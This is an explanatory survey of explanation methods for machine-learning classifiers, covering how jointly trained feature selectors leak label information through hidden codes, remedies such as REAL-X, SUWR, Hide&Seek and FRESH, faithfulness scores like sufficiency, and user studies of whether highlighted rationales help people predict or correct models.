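In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let it select one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image.

The position of the selected pixel can identify the digit, although its brightness alone cannot distinguish ten digits that well. The selector processes the whole image, so it can recognise the digit and then select one pixel for every 0, another for every 1, and so on. Identifying one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits of information, and a choice among 784 positions can carry up to 9.6. The predictor then only has to learn which position stands for which digit.

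Jethani and colleagues prove that the usual training objective favours such a code. The objective rewards accurate predictions and subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. A special symbol replaces each hidden feature, so the predictor's input shows which features the selector chose. Suppose the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. The selector can then assign each class its own feature, which allows perfect accuracy with one feature per example. A selector that shows twenty informative pixels can't be more accurate and incurs a larger penalty, so the best solution never selects more than one feature.

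A code can also convey any uncertainty the input leaves about the label. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, and each selection can stand for a different set of label probabilities, such as 70% for a 3 and 30% for an 8.

Their other proof concerns features that determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The selector's choice of the heart scan therefore signals to the predictor that troponin was abnormal. Showing troponin as well would add to the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best selector always hides it, although it matters for every patient. The proof assumes that each branch, here normal or abnormal troponin, relies on a different set of features.

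### Scoring the selection with a separate model

Training a new predictor on the selected pixels would not expose the code, because the new predictor would learn it too. An ordinary digit classifier is also unsuitable, because it has never processed almost entirely blank images. EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, uses a classifier trained on randomly masked inputs. Each feature has an even chance of being visible, whatever the image shows, so the mask carries no information about the label and the classifier has to rely on the visible values.

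Their remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way. The selector then learns to choose a few features from which that predictor gets the right answer, but the predictor never adapts to the selector. For comparison, they trained INVASE, an earlier selector that can vary the number of features, and BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains the predictor and selector together.

| MNIST | Accuracy of the method's own predictor (%) | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels (%) |
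|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The 11.4% may understate what one pixel reveals, because EVAL-X's classifier sees about half of each image during training and practically never a single pixel, so it has to extrapolate. The criticism of L2X still holds, since no single pixel could support 96% accuracy, but the middle scores are harder to interpret. On synthetic data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of features. EVAL-X's scores were too low by at most 0.027 on the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. REAL-X ranked first under both measures.

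Those synthetic data contain a feature that determines which of two rules produces the label. REAL-X selected it every time, while the three jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% of INVASE's.

On chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts, EVAL-X was 52% to 54% accurate on the joint methods' selections, close to chance, while those methods' own predictors were at least 73% accurate. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether the selections gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

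EVAL-X can miss some codes. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that selects words by how strongly they are associated with a model's predicted label, using nothing else from the model. Explanations of 10 to 100 words built this way passed the EVAL-X test. A separate classifier can predict the label from these words even though they may have played no part in the model's decision.

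### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, define two kinds of leakage and illustrate them with an example equivalent to two coin tosses. The label is the number of heads, so an honest predictor needs both coins to be sure of it. Suppose the selector follows these rules:

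| First coin | Second coin | What the selector shows | Number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | First coin: heads | 2 |
| Tails | Heads | Second coin: heads | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | Second coin: tails | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | Nothing | 0 |

Every display corresponds to a single label, so the predictor is always right, even though it receives only 0.75 coins on average. If we know only that the first coin is heads, the label is equally likely to be 1 or 2, but if we also know the selector's rules, we can tell that it is 2. This is *label leakage*, because knowing that the selector made this choice changes the probabilities of the label. The choice also reveals that the hidden second coin is heads, which is *feature leakage*.

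Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values that selection shows. This condition is strict. Suppose a selector must show exactly one of two coins. The probability of showing each coin may depend only on that coin's value. The two probabilities must also add up to 1 for every combination of values, so neither can depend on the value of either coin.

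Their method, *sequential unmasking without reversion* (SUWR), reveals features in steps, bases each step only on the values already revealed, and never hides a feature again. Because nothing has been revealed at the start, its first choice follows the same probabilities for every input.

They then tested whether existing methods leak. The inputs were ten binary features in five pairs, and the label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features equal 1. The problem is small enough that they could calculate the lowest error any leak-free selector can reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data with built-in feature selection, all had errors below this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted perfectly with two features.

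REAL-X leaks even though its predictor never gets a chance to learn a code. In the coin example, a predictor trained on random masks will predict one head if it receives no coins, 1.5 if it receives one showing heads, and 0.5 if it receives one showing tails. If the selector hides both coins whenever there is exactly one head and otherwise shows one coin, it shows half a coin on average and the average squared error is 0.125. A leak-free selector that shows half a coin on average has an error of 0.375. The error is lower because the selector chooses the display that leads to the right answer, even though the predictor interprets every display correctly.

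Most selectors for text also fail the leak-free condition. If a selector searches a whole review for the strongest words and shows only "fine", we can infer that the review contained nothing stronger. Few people would call that misleading, so leakage in this formal sense doesn't always make an explanation bad. A SUWR selector is guaranteed not to leak, but it would have to choose its first position without reading any words, which is a serious drawback when the important words can be anywhere.

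The loss in predictive performance is smaller on tabular data. In one synthetic dataset where one feature determines which of two rules applies, SUWR always selected that feature, and 20.0% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 41.9% for REAL-X. SUWR's predictions had an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.748 for REAL-X and 0.818 for a predictor that received exactly the right features.

### Switch features and the wrong loss

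*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies *switch features*, which affect the label only through the range their value falls in. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day and show it on every cool one. The predictor learns that a blank means "warm" and is always right, but the explanations make temperature look irrelevant on warm days.

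They trace the problem to the loss. With *S* for the selected features, *x*<sub>S</sub> for their values and *q* for the predictor's probabilities, the intended loss and the one that training actually minimises are, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q(y\mid x_S)+\lambda|S|\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\big[-\log q(y\mid x_S,S)+\lambda|S|\big].$$

In the second, the predictor can tell which features are blank, so it also receives *S*. If the ideal selector for the intended loss is changed to hide the switch feature whenever its value falls in one particular range, the predictions stay equally good because the blank identifies the range. The penalty falls by λ for each input in that range, so the ideal selector cannot minimise the loss used in training. Unlike Jethani and colleagues' proofs, this one doesn't limit the number of classes or require different branches to use different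 features.

A selector can therefore leave out a switch feature at least as often as the feature's value falls in its most common range, with no loss of accuracy. In the standard synthetic data, the switch is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a selector can leave it out at least 50% of the time. INVASE identified the switch as important about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. INVASE found 83% to 90% of the relevant features in these datasets, and leakage accounts for nearly all of its misses, since adding the missed switches would raise this to at least 99.8%.

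Hide&Seek removes the blanks. Its selector gives each feature a weight *m* between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j=m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\hat x_j,$$

where the replacement value comes at random from the overall distribution of feature *j*. A hidden temperature then looks like any other temperature. The formula is differentiable, so the selector and predictor can train together. On the synthetic data, Hide&Seek took 5 seconds, REAL-X 76 seconds and INVASE 79 minutes. The median rate of finding the switch was 100% for both Hide&Seek and REAL-X.

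Independent random draws can produce unlikely combinations of correlated features, which a predictor might learn to recognise. Hide&Seek still found the switch more than 99.4% of the time at every correlation tested, up to 0.9. It was less precise on real credit-card records with synthetic labels, where 28% to 39% of its selections in the switch datasets were irrelevant, compared with 35% to 41% for REAL-X.

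Replacing hidden features with random draws makes it much harder for a selector to build a code, but doesn't rule one out. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible if a selector either kept or replaced each feature completely and drew the replacements from their exact distribution given the features it kept. This holds for a fixed selection, but a selector chooses according to the data. Suppose it keeps a coin toss that lands heads and replaces one that lands tails with a fresh toss. If the predictor receives tails, the original toss must have been tails, even though the selector hid it.

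### When the selector decides the label

In text, a selector can decide the label and still pass on words that look like sensible evidence. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) deliberately build such a model in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. An ordinary classifier first reads the whole review. The selector then passes on the first word if the predicted label is positive, or the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier learns to recover the prediction from this rationale.

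The trick is easy to spot, but they describe a version that is harder to detect. The selector can pass on the three most positive words when the hidden classifier predicts a positive label, and the three most negative words when it predicts a negative one. The rationale then looks reasonable, even though the hidden classifier still determines the label.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this a *dominant selector*. Their example is a film review whose writer found the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that the film was so short. A selector might classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and then select "disappointed" to pass on. The reader would see an acceptable reason for the prediction and miss the real one. The selector needs no code to convey the label, since "disappointed" already suggests a negative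 one.

They use the name *Trojan explanation* for a rationale that carries information in a form the reader wouldn't expect, such as the number of commas or the position of the selected words. Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, should make these less likely because it trains the selector and predictor separately:

1. A support model learns to classify the full texts.
2. Its attention weights or gradients give each word an importance score, and FRESH keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
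3. A new classifier learns to predict the label from the kept words alone.

The classifier's errors never affect the selection, so training cannot produce a code shared by the two parts. FRESH also avoids the difficult gradient estimates of joint training. When it kept 30% of each film review, it predicted the label with an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a model given the full review and 0.87 for Lei and colleagues' method. When it kept 20% of the words in single sentences from film reviews, the drop was larger, with an F1 of 0.81 compared with 0.90 for the full text.

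Separate training still leaves some information about the label in the selection. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict each model's decision from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without the words themselves.

| Decisions predicted from positions alone (%) | Random guessing | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
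| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Long film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Product reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

FRESH has the lowest figure in every row, but it is always above random guessing. Some of this excess may be harmless. For instance, the pattern reveals the length of the text, which may be related to topic. Counts of punctuation and capital letters in the full news articles, together with article length, predicted 41.4% of decisions. The same counts taken from the rationales predicted 43.3% for FRESH and about 47% for the two joint methods, so selection added some information. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results do not prove that the predictors used that information.

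FRESH trains its final classifier on the selected words, so the classifier can learn any regularity in them, including this one. The support model can also act as a dominant selector, since it was trained on the full text to predict the label. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily show why it selected a particular rationale or how the classifier uses it.

The four remedies leave different gaps:

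| Method | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | The predictor trains only on random masks | The selector can choose features that steer the predictor |
| SUWR | The selector uses only values already revealed | No leakage, but the first choice is blind |
| Hide&Seek | Random values replace the blanks | The replacements can still carry some information |
| FRESH | The predictor's errors never reach the selector | The predictor can learn a code, and the selector can decide the label |

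Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose changing the order. In *predict-select-verify*, the predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for words that support this decision, and the predictor must reach the same decision from those words alone. The rationale is presented as evidence for the decision rather than its full basis. Zheng and colleagues object that a model trained on full texts may behave arbitrarily on fragments, and that the selection process also needs to be understandable.

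One test replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", to see whether the rationale changed. People judged that 91 of 100 replacements left the sentiment unchanged, and that the same rationale would still support it in all 91. Among replacements that did not change the model's prediction, the rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for a score-function selector. For HardKuma, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who had seen ten examples tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about as many as by guessing. This instability means that the selector responds to differences people would consider irrelevant, though it does not prove leakage.

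### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual faithfulness scores for rationales come from deleting words. With *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability a model gives label *y* on the full text *x*, and *r* for the rationale,

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid r),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\text{ without }r).$$

Suppose a classifier gives "complaint" a probability of 0.90 for "the waiter was not friendly", 0.88 for "not friendly" and 0.50 for "the waiter was". The rationale "not friendly" has a sufficiency of 0.02, the drop in probability when the other words are removed, and a comprehensiveness of 0.40, the drop when the rationale is removed. A good rationale has low sufficiency, despite the name, and high comprehensiveness, because the prediction should depend on the rationale and change little without the other words.

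Neither score is designed to detect leakage. If a predictor has learned that "the" means a complaint, then "the" is fully sufficient for it. Both scores also depend on how the model handles fragments, which can be ungrammatical and unlike anything in its training data. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that both scores can be inflated without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts.

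Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether good sufficiency scores identify informative rationales. They trained four small language models on each of six datasets in which people had marked the rationales. If sufficiency measures informativeness, rationales with good scores should be easier for a model to recognise, and directing the model's attention to them during training should help it more. They found no clear relationship between sufficiency and either outcome.

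At the extremes, the relationship was often the reverse of what the researchers expected. They compared the 10% of examples with the highest sufficiency scores, where the rationale alone did worst, to the 10% with the lowest. In the task where attention guidance had helped most, the guided BERT model was right 62 percentage points more often on the high-scoring examples. For GPT-Neo, the gap was 75 points. Much of this may result from how sufficiency is calculated. When *y* is the correct label, a sufficiency of 0.8 requires the original model to have given that label a probability of at least 0.8 on the full text, while a sufficiency of −0.8 requires a probability of at most 0.2. High-scoring texts therefore tend to be ones the original model already classified correctly.

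Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how the surrounding words affect the prediction in combination with the rationale, and they suggest calling it *contextual impact*. A score near zero could mean that the rationale is strong, or that the model's prediction is as uncertain with the full text as with the rationale alone. The score can still help compare explanations of the same model, but it is of little use for judging a single rationale.

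### Replacing the tree

Trees need a different test because the downstream model usually receives every word regardless of the tree. In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained the same kind of tree-based network with five kinds of tree. One kind came from a conventional parser and another from ST-Gumbel. The other three were balanced, left-branching and right-branching, regardless of the sentence. They tested the networks on ten tasks and averaged five runs of each.

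The table shows results on four of the tasks for the version in which each word's vector already contains information about the rest of the sentence. The first two columns are accuracies in per cent. The others are BLEU scores for translating a sentence into Chinese and for reproducing it from a single vector.

| Tree | Relation between two nouns | Inference between sentences | Translation | Reproduction |
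|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 68.6 | 82.8 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.2 | 82.9 | 22.3 | 75.3 |
| Balanced | 69.6 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| Left-branching | 67.7 | 82.8 | 21.6 | 72.9 |
| Right-branching | 68.7 | 82.8 | 23.1 | 80.4 |
| None (LSTM in both directions) | 67.4 | 82.8 | 21.3 | 67.0 |

On the seven classification tasks, balanced trees and parsed trees never differed by more than one point. Right-branching trees did best on translation and reproduction. Removing the context from the word vectors didn't restore the parser's advantage. Without that context, right-branching trees scored 54.7 on reproduction, compared with 44.3 for parsed trees.

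Shi and colleagues attribute the results to the number of steps between each word and the top of the tree, where the sentence vector is produced. A network that generates a sentence starts with its first words, and a right-branching tree puts those words closest to the top. A balanced tree puts all words about the same number of steps from the top. Measurements showed that words on the left had more influence on the sentence vector in right-branching trees, which fits this explanation.

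It is risky to read a learned tree as an account of how the model understood the sentence. If a tree groups "not" with "friendly", the grouping may help the network interpret the negation, or it may only place two important words at a convenient depth. We can't tell which from high accuracy, since models using trees that ignore the words altogether are just as accurate. Williams and colleagues' comparison with random trees also supports this caution. ListOps is different, because a wrong grouping there often changes the answer.

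However, Shi and colleagues trained a new network for each kind of tree. Their results show that the tasks can be learned without syntactic trees, but a network trained with one kind of tree might still depend on it. A direct test of faithfulness would keep a trained network fixed, give it a different tree for the same sentence, and measure how much its prediction changes.

Even a changed prediction would be hard to interpret, because regrouping the words always changes the depth of some of them. In a binary tree over words in a fixed order, the depths of the words determine the whole tree. The best available control would keep the few words that matter most, such as "not" and "friendly", at the same depth and rearrange the rest.

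## Studies of whether the structure helps people

Suppose a classifier ignores the "not" in "the waiter was not friendly" and labels the review positive, giving the single word "friendly" as its rationale. A person who sees only that word will guess "positive", which is wrong if the task is to guess the *true label* but right if it is to guess the *model's output*. In a third task, the person sees the whole sentence, the highlighted word and the model's label, and tries to *catch the mistake*. They may notice that the highlight leaves out "not".

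Studies often merge these tasks, although they measure different things. Guessing the true label tests how much the words reveal about the review, and people can do it without knowing that a model exists. Guessing the model's output is a closer test of whether people understand the model, but a good classifier's output is usually the true label, so the two tasks are hard to tell apart. Catching mistakes tests the skill a person needs to check an unreliable model.

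### Ten words from a film review

Chen and colleagues used L2X to pick ten words from each of 500 film reviews to explain a classifier with 90% accuracy. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw only those words and guessed the sentiment. The average of several workers' guesses matched the classifier's label 84.4% of the time. When L2X instead picked one sentence per review to explain a different classifier, the average guess matched that classifier's label 77.4% of the time.

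Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the words help people understand the model's behaviour. But a worker who knew nothing about the classifier and always inferred the true sentiment would have matched it about 90% of the time. The study had no condition with random words, and its accuracy figures exclude reviews whose selected words seemed neutral. Chen and colleagues also point out that people scored only 83.3% with full reviews, but that figure comes from a different paper, and with 500 reviews the sampling error is about three points either way.

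*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) describes a very similar test, in which 30 students judged 50 reviews from ten words of each. It compares L2X with LIME and a new method, AIM. The classifier had labelled every review correctly, so guessing the true label was the same task as guessing the model's output.

| | AIM | L2X | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out undecided answers (%) | 90.1 | 83.0 | 84.1 |
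| Undecided (%) | 8.4 | 12.2 | 19.2 |
| Correct, counting undecided answers as wrong (%) | 83 | 73 | 68 |

The last row is an approximate calculation from the other two rows. It reverses the order of L2X and LIME, so their ranking depends on how the undecided answers are counted.

### Selected words against random words

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, trained selectors to keep between 10% and 50% of a film review, using L2X's relaxation and a penalty that favours unbroken phrases. They added the control that the L2X study lacked, random selections of the same length, also made up of phrases. They asked 110 Mechanical Turk workers to guess the sentiment of 100 reviews. No worker saw two versions of the same review, since the second would have revealed more of the text.

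When workers saw only 10% of the words, their accuracy was 61% with the model's selection and 63% with a random one. Each figure is based on roughly 585 guesses, so the standard error of the difference is about three points. The shortest rationales gave no detectable benefit over random words, but there is no good evidence that they were worse. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (*p* = 0.02), but their test compares which labels the workers chose rather than how often they were right.

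Longer selections did better than random ones. The table shows F1 for the workers' guesses, averaged over positive and negative reviews.

| Share of the review shown | Model's selection (%) | Random selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| 30% | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 40% | 80.5 | 70.5 |
| 50% | 81.5 | 74.5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that rationales of 10% to 30%, the usual range for this dataset, may be too short for people. Length can't be the whole explanation, because people did much better with L2X's ten words, which are about 4% of an average review in its dataset. The penalty for broken phrases may have made Shen and colleagues' selector leave out some of the most telling single words, although the two studies also used different reviews and scoring rules. As in the AIM study, the model had classified every review correctly, so the results can't show whether workers learned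 anything about the model.

Jain and colleagues also used random controls when they tested FRESH, the method that trains its selector and predictor separately. They took 100 film reviews and 100 reading-comprehension questions, showed each rationale to three workers, and compared the majority answer with the true label. Both tasks had two possible answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Reviews, one passage | Reviews, scattered words | Questions, one passage | Questions, scattered words |
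|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 84 | 65 | 65 | 58 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 88 | 84 | 57 | 66 |
| FRESH | 92 | 87 | 69 | 65 |

With rationales marked by people, accuracy was 99% on the reviews and 87% on the questions. Random passages covering about 30% of a review already gave 84%, so FRESH's passages could add only a little. Jain and colleagues report no significance tests. With 100 examples, chance could easily explain the gaps of eight and four points between FRESH's passages and random ones, but not the 22-point gap for scattered words in reviews.

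The workers' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. On the questions, they were slightly more confident with passages from Lei and colleagues' method than with FRESH's (2.90 versus 2.78 on a four-point scale), but their accuracy was 12 points lower.

### Guessing the model's output

In *The Explanation Game* (2020), two annotators guessed the labels of 200 film reviews from selected words shown in shuffled order. For 200 sentence pairs, they saw selected words from the first sentence and all of the second, and judged whether the second followed from the first. The paper scores these guesses against both the classifier's output and the true label. A simple model did the same tasks.

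| Agreement (%) | People with classifier | People with true label | Machine with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: Lei and colleagues' method | 79.0 | 75.0 | 93.5 |
| Reviews: HardKuma | 83.8 | 80.8 | 93.5 |
| Reviews: jointly trained explainer | 96.8 | 89.3 | 98.5 |
| Pairs: Lei and colleagues' method | 74.5 | 86.8 | 76.0 |
| Pairs: HardKuma | 79.3 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Pairs: jointly trained explainer | 58.0 | 70.0 | 93.5 |

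On the sentence pairs, for all ten automatic methods in the study, people's answers matched the true label more often than they matched the classifier's prediction, by 8 to 13 points. People were evidently solving the problem themselves, and they often didn't repeat the classifier's mistakes. Measuring only their agreement with the true label would have overestimated how well they could predict the classifier.

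The jointly trained explainer shows how leakage can affect the second task. It learns to choose words from which the machine reader can recover the classifier's output, and it is given that output for some of its training examples. Like a dominant selector, it could therefore pick words that indicate the output, whatever the classifier's reason for it. A person would then predict the output almost perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier reached it. The 96.8% for film reviews is compatible with this but doesn't prove it. Training also included safeguards, such as a ban on very common words like "the" and a term that made the explainer predict the classifier's internal state.

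On the sentence pairs, the machine reader recovered 93.5% of the classifier's decisions from the explainer's words, while people recovered 58%. People probably did worse because the explainer and the machine reader had learned a code that meant little to humans. Leakage can therefore raise people's scores if the code uses words with their ordinary meaning, and lower them otherwise.

A study can keep a rationale from giving away the answer by withholding it during the test. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested 1,150 participants this way on image classifiers. Participants who received explanations saw them only while learning how a model behaves, then predicted its output on new images without explanations. One control group learned without explanations and another with uninformative heatmaps.

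*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) applies the same idea to text. Participants tried to make a classifier less confident by editing texts, and they saw highlighted words only during training. For a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, seeing the weights helped them do better in the test. For BERT, a much more complex language model, the usual highlights for individual texts helped no more than having no explanation, but word weights from a simple model trained to imitate BERT did help. Those weights describe BERT's behaviour across all texts, while a rationale covers only one text and so may be harder to apply to the next.

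Two studies from 2026 examined explanations that language models write in full sentences. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanation could help when it stated a rule that the model also applied to the follow-up, but it was less useful when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention. A few extracted words rarely state a rule. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared full-sentence explanations with descriptions of which input features mattered. It found that the benefit varied with the model and the format, but a language model made the predictions instead of people.

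### Catching the model's mistakes

If a model is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to trust it will improve their accuracy. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that in a deception-detection task where the model was much more accurate than people, even random heatmaps significantly increased their trust in its predictions. Improved accuracy alone therefore does not show that people used the content of an explanation.

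In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) avoided this problem by choosing comments on which the model often failed. Their model had a jointly trained selector and predictor. They asked 480 Mechanical Turk workers, 80 in each of six conditions, to read 48 Wikipedia comments each. For each comment, the workers predicted which of four bands contained the share of other people who had called it toxic, and they earned five cents for every correct answer. Workers who saw the model's predictions also read in the instructions that the model was "not entirely reliable".

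| Condition | Accuracy (%) | False negatives (%) | False positives (%) | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 37.5 | 39.6 | 22.9 | – |
| People alone | 54.4 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8 | 34.6 | 13.5 | 9.9 |

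Adding highlights to the prediction changed accuracy by 0.1 points (*p* = 0.96). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Seeing the prediction raised people's agreement with the model from 43.2% to 53.5%. The increased agreement helped them when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the highlights did not change this.

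The highlights did affect which mistakes people made. When shown without the model's prediction, they reduced false positives (*p* = 0.03) but increased false negatives (*p* = 0.004). One reason may be that the selector highlights little or nothing in a comment the model classifies as harmless, so a reader who concentrates on the highlighted words can miss a toxic remark that the model also missed.

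The clearest benefit was speed. Highlights saved about two seconds per comment when people also saw the prediction (*p* = 0.03). But the results were about the same with keyword highlights, which came from a separate, much simpler classifier and didn't necessarily match the model's reasons. The workers may have used the highlights to find rude words quickly, without learning much about the model.

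Carton and colleagues suggest that the hard part of the task is predicting how the public will react to a phrase, and a highlight doesn't help with that. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues instead gave people written explanations of the social biases that a statement implies. Unlike highlights, which mark words the reader can already see, these explanations add information. On hard toxic examples, performance improved by 2.4% with machine-written explanations and 7.2% with expert-written ones.

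### Alignments and trees

The most direct test of alignments concerns translation. In *Effects of Word Alignment Visualization on Post-Editing Quality & Speed*, Schwartz, Lacruz and Bystrova (2015) asked six Russian–English translation students to correct machine translations of two news articles. Each student corrected one article with lines linking the source words to their translations, and the other without. An experienced translator graded the results on a scale from 2 to 12. The average was 8.35 with the links and 7.85 without (*p* = 0.027), and all six students did better with them. They also took 33 minutes with the links instead of 40, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.08).

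For Spanish–English, the ten students averaged 8.22 with links and 8.02 without, a difference that was not significant. The Spanish translations were already better, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the links mainly help people repair bad translations. The study is some evidence that alignments help people correct a model's mistakes, but it had very few participants and used translation systems that predate current neural models. It doesn't show that the students could predict what the system would do.

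*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) tests explanations that align two images by matching patches of one to patches of the other, with 709 users in total. People and the classifier together were more accurate than either alone, but the classifier's confidence determined which images went to people. That division of labour could account for much of the gain even if the matched patches did not help people.

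No study appears to have given people a latent parse tree and measured whether it helped them. The closest studies used other kinds of tree. In *Correcting Automatic Translations through Collaborations between MT and Monolingual Target-Language Users* (Albrecht, Hwa and Marai, 2009), eight people who didn't know Chinese corrected machine translations of Chinese text. A display of word alignments, parse trees, dictionary entries and example sentences raised the quality of their corrections from 0.42 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, with more than 98% confidence, but they took 2.5 times as long. Some participants found the trees useful for dividing up long sentences. However, the trees came from a conventional parser, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the other aids.

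*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018) builds a tree of phrases to explain a sentiment classifier that doesn't itself use a tree. Eleven graduate students tried to pick the more accurate of two classifiers by comparing their explanations. They did better than chance with the tree, but not significantly better than with a flat version that scored the words without grouping them. The students gave only 33 answers per method on text, too few to detect a modest benefit. They ranked the tree significantly higher than the flat version for how much it inspired trust.
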